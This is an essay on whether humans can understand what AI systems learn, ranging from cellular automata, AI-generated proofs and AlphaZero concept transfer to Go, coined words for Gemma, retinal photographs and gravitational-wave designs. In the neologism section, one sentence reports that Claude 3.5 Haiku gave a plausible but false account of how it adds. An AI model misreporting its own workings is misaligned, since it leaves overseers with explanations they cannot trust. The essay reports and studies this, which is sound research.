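A short rule can also have complicated consequences, as in the Game of Life. Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* discusses simpler programs of the same kind, called cellular automata, which colour a row of cells and then use a fixed rule to colour the next row. In rule 30, a cell's new colour depends on its old colour and those of its two neighbours. The cell becomes black if exactly one of these is true: its left neighbour is black, or at least one of the other two cells is black. If the first row has a single black cell, the middle cell's colours in successive rows are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 (1 for black, 0 for white), and the sequence continues in a way that looks random.

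Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if predicting what it will do takes about as much work as going through its steps. Adding up the whole numbers to a trillion is reducible, because a short formula gives the total. According to Wolfram, much of what happens in nature has no such formula. He reasons that predicting a system is a computation, and that people, computers and natural systems perform computations that are at most equally sophisticated, so none of them can systematically predict the others with much less work. This is a broad hypothesis, not a theorem, although computer scientists have proved that some problems need at least a certain number of steps.

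On this view, science is possible because even an irreducible system has "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that can be predicted with little computation. Wolfram trained a network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton and asked it to continue the pattern. It usually predicted simple behaviour correctly but complicated behaviour only roughly, and its small errors grew. We can't infer from one small network how larger ones will perform, but if Wolfram's hypothesis is right, they will also fail where no shortcut exists.

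Irreducibility therefore gives no reason to think that machines understand what people can't. If a network predicts a system with far less work than a simulation would take, it has found a pocket, and people may be able to describe that pocket briefly even if they would never have found it. In 2000 Wolfram had a computer search through possible axioms for logic. It found that the whole of basic logic follows from

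((a·b)·c)·(a·((a·c)·a)) = c

where x·y means "x and y are not both true". This uses six operations, and the simplest system known before had used nine. Wolfram admits that he could never have constructed the axiom himself, but it fits on one line.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and called such knowledge tacit. One of his examples is a medical student learning to diagnose lung disease from X-rays. At first the student sees only the heart, the ribs and a few blotches, and suspects that the experts are making the rest up. After some weeks of looking at pictures while the experts discuss them, the student begins to see the lungs, then scars and signs of disease. The student needs both the pictures and the experts' words to learn this.

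Polanyi also discussed cycling. A cyclist who starts to tip to one side steers towards that side, and for a given angle of tilt, the sharpness of the curve must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off, because there is no time to work out the curve.

So people may learn a pattern only by practice even though somebody can state it correctly in a sentence, because the sentence does not pass on the skill. The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar in the 1970s among scientists trying to build a new type of laser. None of those he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone. They also needed contact with people who had made one work.

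Some knowledge will probably always be tacit. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle pointed out that if people had to consult a second rule to apply a first, and a third to apply the second, they could never begin, so at some point they must be able to act without consulting a rule. His argument shows that people need some ability beyond a description in order to use it, but it doesn't identify any pattern that nobody could describe.

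The lung classifier learned from examples, as the student did, but its skill is much easier to pass on. Engineers can copy its parameters to another computer, which will then read scans exactly as well. A radiologist who read the same 20 million numbers would learn nothing about reading scans. So whether a statement can convey a skill depends on who or what receives it.

### From long patterns to a limit on understanding

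The idea that machines have found patterns beyond human understanding depends mainly on length. Set out in full, the argument might go like this:

1. Some models predict well by using patterns that nobody has put into words.
2. Some of these patterns have no statement short enough for a person to keep in mind.
3. A person can understand a pattern only by keeping a statement of it in mind.
4. No notebook, group of people or new concept can get round this.
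5. Therefore, some patterns that machines use will always be beyond human understanding.

Few people would dispute that models use patterns nobody has put into words. The networks that learned from invisible changes to photographs are a good example.

One reply is that the patterns are expressible, because a network's parameters already express them. The classifier's 20 million numbers, with instructions for multiplying and adding them, determine what it will do with any scan. This is a good answer to the claim that the classifier's method cannot be put into words. But the argument is about statements that a person can keep in mind, and this one would fill more than 66,000 pages at 300 numbers to a page. Even someone who could take it all in would understand how the model works, but would not necessarily understand lung cancer.

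Another reply is that people can understand a statement together, with the help of written records, even if none of them can keep the whole of it in mind. No engineer remembers every part of an airliner, but a team with good records can work out what would happen if the wings were longer. Mathematicians have classified all the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, although the original proof runs to more than 10,000 pages by about 100 authors.

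This refutes the third premise as it stands, but only for things that divide into parts with few connections between them. Airliner designers divide the plane up deliberately, so that an engine specialist needs to know only a little about the wings. Training a network doesn't divide it up this way. If a million people each memorised 20 of the classifier's parameters, together they would know every number without understanding how any parameter contributes to a diagnosis. Humphreys raised a similar doubt about groups when he defined essential opacity.

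The best reply is that people can learn new concepts. Someone who had never thought of odd numbers would have to describe the first tower by listing the 524,288 combinations that turn the light on, but could describe it in one sentence after learning the concept. A pattern whose description seems hopelessly long today may have a short one once somebody thinks of the right concept.

New concepts would not shorten most tables of coin tosses, because defining the concepts would take as many words as using them saved. But a network can't learn such tables from a sample. For a pattern that a network *has* learned, nobody knows how short the best description might be. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that, for any fixed set of axioms, there is a length beyond which nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular table has no much shorter description. People who call a pattern irreducibly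 long usually do so because no one has found a short description. An investigator who checked the tower's switches in groups of up to 19 would also have found none.

Brains are finite, so some regularities must be too complicated for any person to understand, and probably for any team. No one has shown that a model in use depends on one of them. It is much more plausible that people will go on using some models for years before anyone finds the concepts needed to understand them.

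### Proofs that people have checked but not grasped

Several proofs from 2026 show that people can have a complete and certainly correct statement and still be far from understanding it. In September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The agents produced a 166-page manuscript and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

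Mathematicians accepted the proof but struggled to follow it. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it. The proof's 166 pages can't be the whole explanation, since mathematicians often read papers that long. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper does not explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how one idea contributes to another. A reader could therefore check every line and still not see why the equations break down.

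*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) distinguishes two notions of proof. A logical proof is one that a mechanical procedure can check. An intelligible proof conveys ideas that mathematicians can grasp, connect with what they know and use elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could construct a very complicated logical proof without first grasping the main ideas. Ideas without a complete proof can cause problems. William Thurston had a major insight into the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, but other mathematicians complained that his incomplete proofs could block progress in the field instead of inspiring it.

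De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI has answered the problem but not yet really solved it. They use "solved" more strictly than most people do, since the question was whether the equations can break down, and we now know that they can. But the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offered the prize, had written that it wanted a proof because a proof gives understanding as well as certainty.

Understanding comes in degrees. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three newer AI-assisted proofs by how well people have "digested" them. The first, about a simpler set of fluid equations, is written for human readers. The second deals with the Navier–Stokes equations when no outside force acts on the fluid. People can read it with some effort, and its strategy is clear: use a computer to find an approximate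 solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact one lies close by. The third proves the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous claim related to the distribution of prime numbers, and exists only in Lean. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, it has 17.4 million lines, which would take about 201 days to read at one line per second without sleeping.

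Some of these difficulties may not last long. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems it is very hard to compute approximate solutions even slightly better than those the known methods give. Aaronson (2026) reported the next day, in *The Mathocalypse*, that Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked towards a proof for many years, thought it read like something "written by someone who's on psychedelics". She then studied it with several other experts, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture, and with the AI model GPT-6 Astra. Within a month she had given two lectures on it and planned a two-hour talk, half on background and half on the new construction. Aaronson, who is married to her, wrote that she probably understood it as well as anyone.

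This is a single case, and the people involved had spent much of their careers on the subject, but it is good evidence that a group with the right concepts can turn an almost unreadable statement into something one person can explain in an afternoon. They had an advantage over doctors with an opaque classifier, who can't look up what its parameters mean. Every term in a Lean proof has a definition that a confused reader can look up and trace back to concepts people invented.

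Conferences also have to deal with authors who may not understand their own papers. *Explaining the New Policies* sets out new rules for the 2027 meeting of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science. STOC's committee says AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. It worries that such authors couldn't answer basic questions about their own talks. Authors may use AI, but each may submit at most five papers, under their own name, and the organisers publish every submission. STOC lists 1,665 papers for 2027, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

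Authors must also send a video of 20 to 30 minutes. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require at least one author to appear in person and explain the problem, the main ideas of the proof, and how the authors overcame the difficulties. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

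The video should expose authors who have no idea what their paper says. It is a weaker test of those who have rehearsed an AI-written explanation, because reviewers can't interrupt a recording to ask what would happen if an assumption were dropped. That question would probably distinguish authors who understand the proof from those who have only memorised a summary.

### Whether anything could be untranslatable

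Lean proofs, however long, are written in a language people know. Some philosophers have asked whether there could be thoughts, or whole ways of thinking, that no human language could express. In 1974 Donald Davidson denied that the idea makes sense. Suppose explorers claim that the complicated noises some creatures make are a language nobody could ever translate. Davidson asked what evidence they could have. To treat the noises as speech, the explorers must take the creatures to believe and mean certain things, such as that it is raining, and someone who can work that out has begun to translate.

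The explorers might say that the creatures hold true beliefs in a language of their own. Davidson replied that people understand what it is for a sentence to be true only through examples like "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", and that giving such an example means translating the sentence. He also rejected the appeal to partial failures of translation. If a friend points at a two-masted boat that looks like a ketch and calls it a yawl, the friend may have misjudged the position of a mast or may use the word "yawl" differently. Interpreters can only decide which by assuming that they and the speaker agree about most things, so they can never show that someone's concepts are entirely different from their own.

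Thomas Nagel objected in 1986 that this makes reality depend too much on what people can conceive. He imagined a world where everyone had a permanent mental age of nine. They could talk and hold many true beliefs, but could never understand general relativity. A philosopher among them who argued that nothing lies beyond their concepts would be wrong. Similarly, some more capable beings might understand things that humans never could.

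Davidson could point out that the children would be able to translate much of what adults say, so the failure is not complete. But Nagel needs only partial failure. If the adults told the children when each eclipse would occur, and were always right, the children would have excellent evidence that the adults knew something they could not follow. People have the same kind of evidence about networks. They can tell from a classifier's results that it has detected something without first interpreting its internal states, whereas Davidson's explorers would have to interpret the noises first. A follower of Davidson could answer that good results show only that the classifier responds to a regularity, not that it has a concept to translate.

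Jerry Fodor and Colin McGinn gave a more biological reason to expect limits. Fodor argued in 1983 that any mind has some fixed means of forming concepts, which will suit some subjects and not others. This is uncontroversial for spiders, and it would be surprising if humans were the only exception. McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys can never grasp what an electron is, and he suspected that humans can never grasp whatever explains consciousness.

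Critics reply that monkeys can't even ask about electrons, whereas people can ask about consciousness and can combine words and symbols in endless new ways. People can also reason correctly about a space with 20 dimensions, which nobody can picture. This difference is real, but people could have infinitely many thoughts available to them and still be unable to think some others, just as the infinite set of even numbers contains no odd ones.

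These arguments make it plausible that human minds have bounds, but they don't show that networks have gone beyond them. Fazi (2021) comes closer to that claim in *Beyond Human*, using the example of a program that learns to recognise a handwritten zero. A person might notice that the zero resembles an upright oval, while the program detects complicated patterns of lighter and darker pixels that no person would have picked out. Fazi calls these two ways of abstracting incommensurable, meaning that no common standard exists for measuring one against the other. Fazi argues that sharing an abstraction requires some common experience, which people and machines lack, so there may be nothing in a network to translate into human terms.

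The example shows that networks can classify things in unfamiliar ways, but not that people could never describe how. People wrote the zeros and labelled them, so the program and its builders have at least the task in common. GraphCast's cyclone feature shows that a network's abstractions sometimes match human ones closely enough for researchers to use them. Networks also compute everything using operations that people invented, such as multiplication and addition, so each feature has an exact definition in human terms. That definition may be millions of numbers long, too long to keep in mind, but this doesn't make it untranslatable. Fazi could fairly reply that such a definition specifies how to calculate a feature but not what the feature is about.

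The history of the word "incommensurable" also suggests a less drastic conclusion. Greek mathematicians applied the idea to lengths such as the side and diagonal of a square. No unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. Yet anyone can state exactly how the two lengths are related, because a square drawn on the diagonal has twice the area of the original.

Fazi describes networks' models as inexpressible only "at present", and cites Thomas Kuhn's distinction between translating a term and interpreting it. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, which they thought burning things gave off. No modern word means the same, and replacing it with "oxygen" or "heat" turns many of their sentences into nonsense. Historians can still understand these sentences because they have learned how the chemists used the word, much as a child learns a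 first language without translating it. People will not need a translation of a network's features if they can learn them in the same way, from enough well-chosen examples.

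## Attempts to teach people what machines have learned

Chess coaches have long taught by example. They set a student several positions on one theme, such as sacrificing a piece, and the student learns the idea by looking for the right moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, used this method to teach grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess only by playing against itself. The researchers first had to find ideas that the grandmasters didn't already have.

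### Looking for new ideas in AlphaZero

Before AlphaZero moves, it searches through possible continuations, and a network estimates how good the resulting positions are. The search records the line of play it selected and worse lines it rejected. Schut and colleagues assumed that the idea behind a selected line would appear as a direction in the network's activity, so they represented each idea by a list of weights, one for every unit in a layer. A position's score for an idea is the sum of each unit's activity multiplied by its weight. The right weights should score the selected line above the rejected one at every step, or below it if the plan is meant to prevent something.

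Suppose a layer had only three units, with activities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2 in the selected line and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 in the rejected one. The weights 0, 1 and 0 pass because the selected line scores higher, at 0.9 against 0.3. The weights 4, 2 and −1 also pass, with scores of 3.6 and 2.0. Many lists of weights would pass, so the method looks for one whose weights are as small as possible in total, which leaves most of them at zero. One layer the researchers searched has 16,384 units, and the weights had to pass at every step of several such comparisons.

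The researchers started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, to avoid ideas that every good player knows. The versions were close in strength (the better one would score about 61% against the other), so the differences probably reflected things the program had learned late in training.

Most of the candidates were still useless, often because they applied to just one position. The researchers therefore checked whether each idea could be taught to another network. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the idea. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students trained on these positions improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

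The last filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each list of weights twice, once from the network's activity during grandmasters' games and once from its activity during AlphaZero's own games. They kept an idea only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which eliminated 27.1% of the remaining ideas. Out of 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would survive both filters.

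This test of novelty is limited, because it shows only that the network's activity in human games captures an idea less well, and a player could have had the idea without it leaving much trace in that activity. There is other evidence, though, that strong chess networks depart from human concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that the early layers of a different network encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but the deeper layers did so with only 50–65% accuracy. Schut and colleagues had also looked for new ideas in their network's last layers.

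### Four grandmasters

In one of the positions, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to e3, where it would help control the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5 instead. Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3 after all. The detour weakens the defence of Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later White gives up the queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop, which together count as six. White then stands better, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

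Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve a set of puzzles, four for each idea. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and finally tried a new set based on the same ideas. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the first set twice. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

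| Player | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16.

All four players improved, and their combined total rose from 13 correct solutions out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Luck alone would rarely produce so large a rise if the two sets were equally hard. But five of the eleven extra solutions came from the player who had started with none and so could not have done worse. The players improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

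A bigger weakness is the lack of a control group. Players who had just seen a dozen strange solutions may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it less likely with players who search for unusual ideas for a living. They could have tested it by showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, much as they had trained some of the student networks on random positions. If those grandmasters had improved just as much, it would have meant that the players were learning AlphaZero's general style.

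Finding the move also doesn't prove that a player has grasped the idea. One grandmaster explained a queen move by listing what it prevented, what it protected and which pawn advance it prepared, so he or she could put at least some of the understanding into words. Yet even the researchers found it hard to state what the puzzles for a single idea had in common. Changing the position would be a more revealing test. Someone who understands the queen sacrifice should reject it when Black's pawn is still on its starting square, whereas someone who has only learned that AlphaZero often plays sacrifices might play it anyway.

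### Go after move 37

Go players have had longer to learn from a machine. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, next to one of Lee's on the fourth. Players had been taught to avoid this so early in a game because it lets the opponent take too much territory along the side. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would make the move. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, said after losing to a later version in 2017 that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

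Professional Go players soon began to play better. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million of their moves from 1950 to 2021. They compared the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the best move found by KataGo, another superhuman program. Average quality had changed little for 66 years, but rose substantially after 2016. New moves improved most. Before 2016, the first move in a game that departed from all earlier recorded games scored about 0.61 points below other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.09 points.

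The players may have memorised some of the programs' moves, but this can't explain the whole improvement. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves after the 20th also improved, although by then 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. So did players' replies when an opponent had just departed from the program's recommendations.

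*Computers and chess masters* describes further evidence that AI caused the improvement. Go players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. However, Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games played since 1600 and found that AI had disrupted the choice of opening moves only modestly and briefly. Beheim looked mainly at the first two moves, which leave much less room for new ideas than the 60 moves that Shin and colleagues examined.

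Go players can also test a program's moves interactively, which the four grandmasters could not do. A player who doesn't see why a move is good can try different replies and see how the program counters each one. Hall and Vold argue in *AI can uncover humanity's unknown unknowns* that people should learn new ways of thinking from AI instead of just using its results. The improvement in unfamiliar positions suggests that some Go players have done so, although better moves are not direct evidence of what the players could explain.

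### A strategy passed on without words

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a simpler task that did have a control group and also checked what people could put into words. The 1,155 participants made ten moves through a network of points and links, and each link won or lost them points, from −50 to +400. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the links worth 400. People rarely found it because they tend to avoid losses, but a learning program found it in under five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks.

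The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three of the first eight players were copies of the program. Players in later generations chose a player from the previous generation by score, then watched and copied that player's moves. Nobody passed on written advice. Every network was new, so copying a particular route did not help.

Of the 600 people in the groups without machines, only one discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In nine of the 15 groups that had started with machines, people were still using it in the last generation, long after the machines had gone. When researchers asked players in these 15 groups to describe their approach, about 30–50% mentioned accepting losses, which their teachers had never told them to do.

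So people can work out a rule by watching a machine and then state it themselves. But the researchers had designed a task whose best strategy fits in one sentence. The result gives some reason to hope that people can learn other patterns that are hard to find but easy to state, like the rule for the tower with 20 switches. It provides little evidence about whether they can learn a pattern whose shortest known statement is very long.

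### Inventing words to share with a model

Another approach is to create new words for people and language models to share. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, who doubted that existing words were adequate for understanding AI, proposed this in 2025. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025).

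A language model stores each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers added a made-up word and initially gave it the embedding of an ordinary, unrelated word. They then collected questions that ended by using the new word to request a kind of answer, and paired them with answers that shared a trait, such as being very short. Training adjusted only the new word's embedding, so the word's meaning depended on how the original model processed that embedding.

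The method worked well for most of the first seven traits tested. Gemma's usual answers averaged 787 words and the short examples averaged 90, a gap of 697. The new word for short answers closed 105% of this gap, reducing the average to about 55 words. Across the seven traits, the new words closed 92% of the gap on average, though the word for long answers closed only 36%.

Next the researchers asked Gemma what the words meant. It had never seen a definition of any of them, but it described the word for wrong answers as indicating "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The researchers used another model to turn Gemma's replies to a dozen questions into one long description of each word. A model can easily give a plausible but false account of itself, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did of how it adds, so they tested each description by putting it into the request in place of the word.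 A good description should change the answers in the same way as the word. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, while the best single-word synonyms closed 39%.

Some of the synonyms made little sense to people, and Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. Gemma's synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers was "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened the answers of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to four. Asking Gemma for a "tiny" answer made its answers wrong more often, and asking for an "unrivaled" one made them more flattering.

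Such words are a problem for anyone who hopes to learn from a model's descriptions. "Lack" passed the test because it changed what the models did, but readers would not guess that it meant "brief". To find out whether a description helps people, researchers would have to ask people to use it to predict the model's answers, or to sort answers that fit the word from answers that don't.

In most of these experiments, people had also chosen the meaning in advance. One trait came closer to a pattern that a machine had learned and people hadn't. Answers had this trait if a stronger Gemini model assigned them a higher probability than it assigned to Gemma's usual answers. Such answers are hard to describe. The new word produced them 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers put five examples in the request instead. The word is useful for controlling the model, but people still needed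 a description of what the answers had in common.

### Three patterns that people managed to name

In medicine, law and mathematics, people have been able to describe a pattern after a model's success showed them that there was one to find. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the tissue at the back of the eye. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, it would rank them correctly about 97% of the time. Eye doctors had not known that the photographs contained this information.

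Five years later Parsa Delavari and colleagues looked for visible differences between men's and women's eyes. They trained their own network, studied coloured maps of the areas that affected its output, and wrote down 14 possible differences. Nine appeared in a second set of photographs, and five of those appeared again in a third. Men's eyes, for example, had a longer and more branched network of blood vessels and a darker area around the point where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The researchers then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had done no better than chance at telling the sexes apart before the training and did much better afterwards.

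The fresh photographs were essential, because nine of the 14 guesses failed at least one of the two tests. The other five describe real differences between eyes, whether or not the network relies on them. The study did not establish why the eyes differ, so the doctors have learned to recognise a pattern they cannot explain.

Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how American judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial. They found that a model given only a defendant's police photograph could account for up to half of the predictable variation in these decisions. To find out which features the model was using, they generated artificial faces with a second network and gradually altered them to raise or lower the model's predicted chance of jail. They showed people pairs of these faces and asked them to describe the difference. People noticed that the faces with a lower predicted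 chance of jail looked better groomed. When the researchers repeated the procedure to find a feature other than grooming, people noticed that the faces with a lower predicted chance of jail were also fuller.

Other people then rated real photographs for both qualities, and the ratings helped predict the judges' decisions even after the researchers accounted for race and other known factors. "Well-groomed" is a familiar term, so this pattern was inexpressible only in the weak sense that nobody had thought to express it. The ratings do not establish that grooming sways judges, because a tidy-looking defendant may also have been sober when arrested or have a family who can help, and a judge could be responding to that.

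The third example is about elliptic curves, which have equations such as y² = x³ − x. Mathematicians use a curve's rank to measure how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. They also count solutions in a kind of clock arithmetic, where only the remainder after dividing by a prime number p matters. If p is 5, this equation has seven solutions. One is x = 2 and y = 1, because 2³ − 2 is 6, which leaves a remainder of 1. For most primes, p minus the number of solutions is called aₚ, which here is 5 − 7, or −2.

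Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver found that fairly simple machine-learning programs could sort curves by rank using a list of these values. In 2022 they and Alexey Pozdnyakov, then an undergraduate, averaged aₚ over thousands of curves of the same rank and similar complexity, and plotted the average for each prime in order. The values for a single curve look random, but the averages rose and fell in waves, and the waves for rank 0 and rank 1 were almost mirror images. The team named the waves murmurations, after the shifting shapes of starling flocks.

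In 2023 Nina Zubrilina proved a formula for such waves in modular forms, functions that are closely connected to elliptic curves. This success is the most complete of the three, because people now have a proof as well as a name for the pattern, and it involved the simplest models. Mathematicians could have drawn the same graph decades earlier, but they had mostly studied curves one at a time and had no particular reason to average across them.

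### Designs that physicists could not follow

The physicist Mario Krenn, of the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable, because physicists aim to understand everything from first principles. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports his views, summarising an excerpt from a book by the reporter Grace Huckins.

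Krenn's own work shows how this could happen. With Rana Adhikari and Yehonathan Drori, he built a program called Urania to design detectors for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that colliding black holes produce. Existing detectors split a laser beam, send the halves down long tunnels and compare them when they return. Urania starts with a large arrangement of lasers, mirrors and other parts, and repeatedly adjusts their settings to make the simulated detector more sensitive. In 2025 the team published 50 designs that performed better in simulations than the best human plans for future detectors.

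Adhikari recalled that the first designs from this work looked like a mess and had none of the symmetry a person would aim for. One sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before it left the detector. The physicists took months to work out that the ring probably reduced quantum noise through a principle that Russian theorists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried in practice. Adhikari estimated that a detector built this way from the start would have been 10–15% more sensitive.

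These designs are opaque in a different way from the lung classifier. The equations for lasers and mirrors are well known, so anyone can remove a mirror from the simulation and calculate what happens. The physicists lacked an explanation for the arrangement as a whole, but they could look for one by changing it piece by piece. A doctor can alter a scan and run the classifier again, but the result doesn't show what a real tumour would do.

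Krenn is hopeful that tools of this kind, perhaps including AI, will break difficult solutions into pieces that people can manage. The Unique Games proof is an encouraging precedent, since Dana Moshkovitz worked through it with help from colleagues and an AI model. In 2022 Krenn and colleagues proposed a demanding test for a machine that teaches science. A student learns a theory from either a person or a machine, and a referee then questions the student and the teacher separately in various situations. If the referee finds the student's explanations as good as the teacher's, Krenn and colleagues would say the teacher understands the theory. Unlike a puzzle score, this test would show whether the student can answer new questions.

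Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who worked on both the AlphaZero and the new-word experiments, aims more modestly to pass on at least some of what a network has learned. Kim borrows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone of proximal development, the range of things that a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. World champions were good students for AlphaZero because its ideas were only slightly beyond them. Newsroom America reports that Huckins doubts this will work elsewhere, because science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles and scientists would want to explain their methods to their colleagues. The retinal photographs come close to such puzzles, because each has a known answer and doctors can practise on as many as they like. But Delavari and colleagues had to find the signs before they could teach them, and such exercises would be harder to set for a feature that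 no one has isolated.
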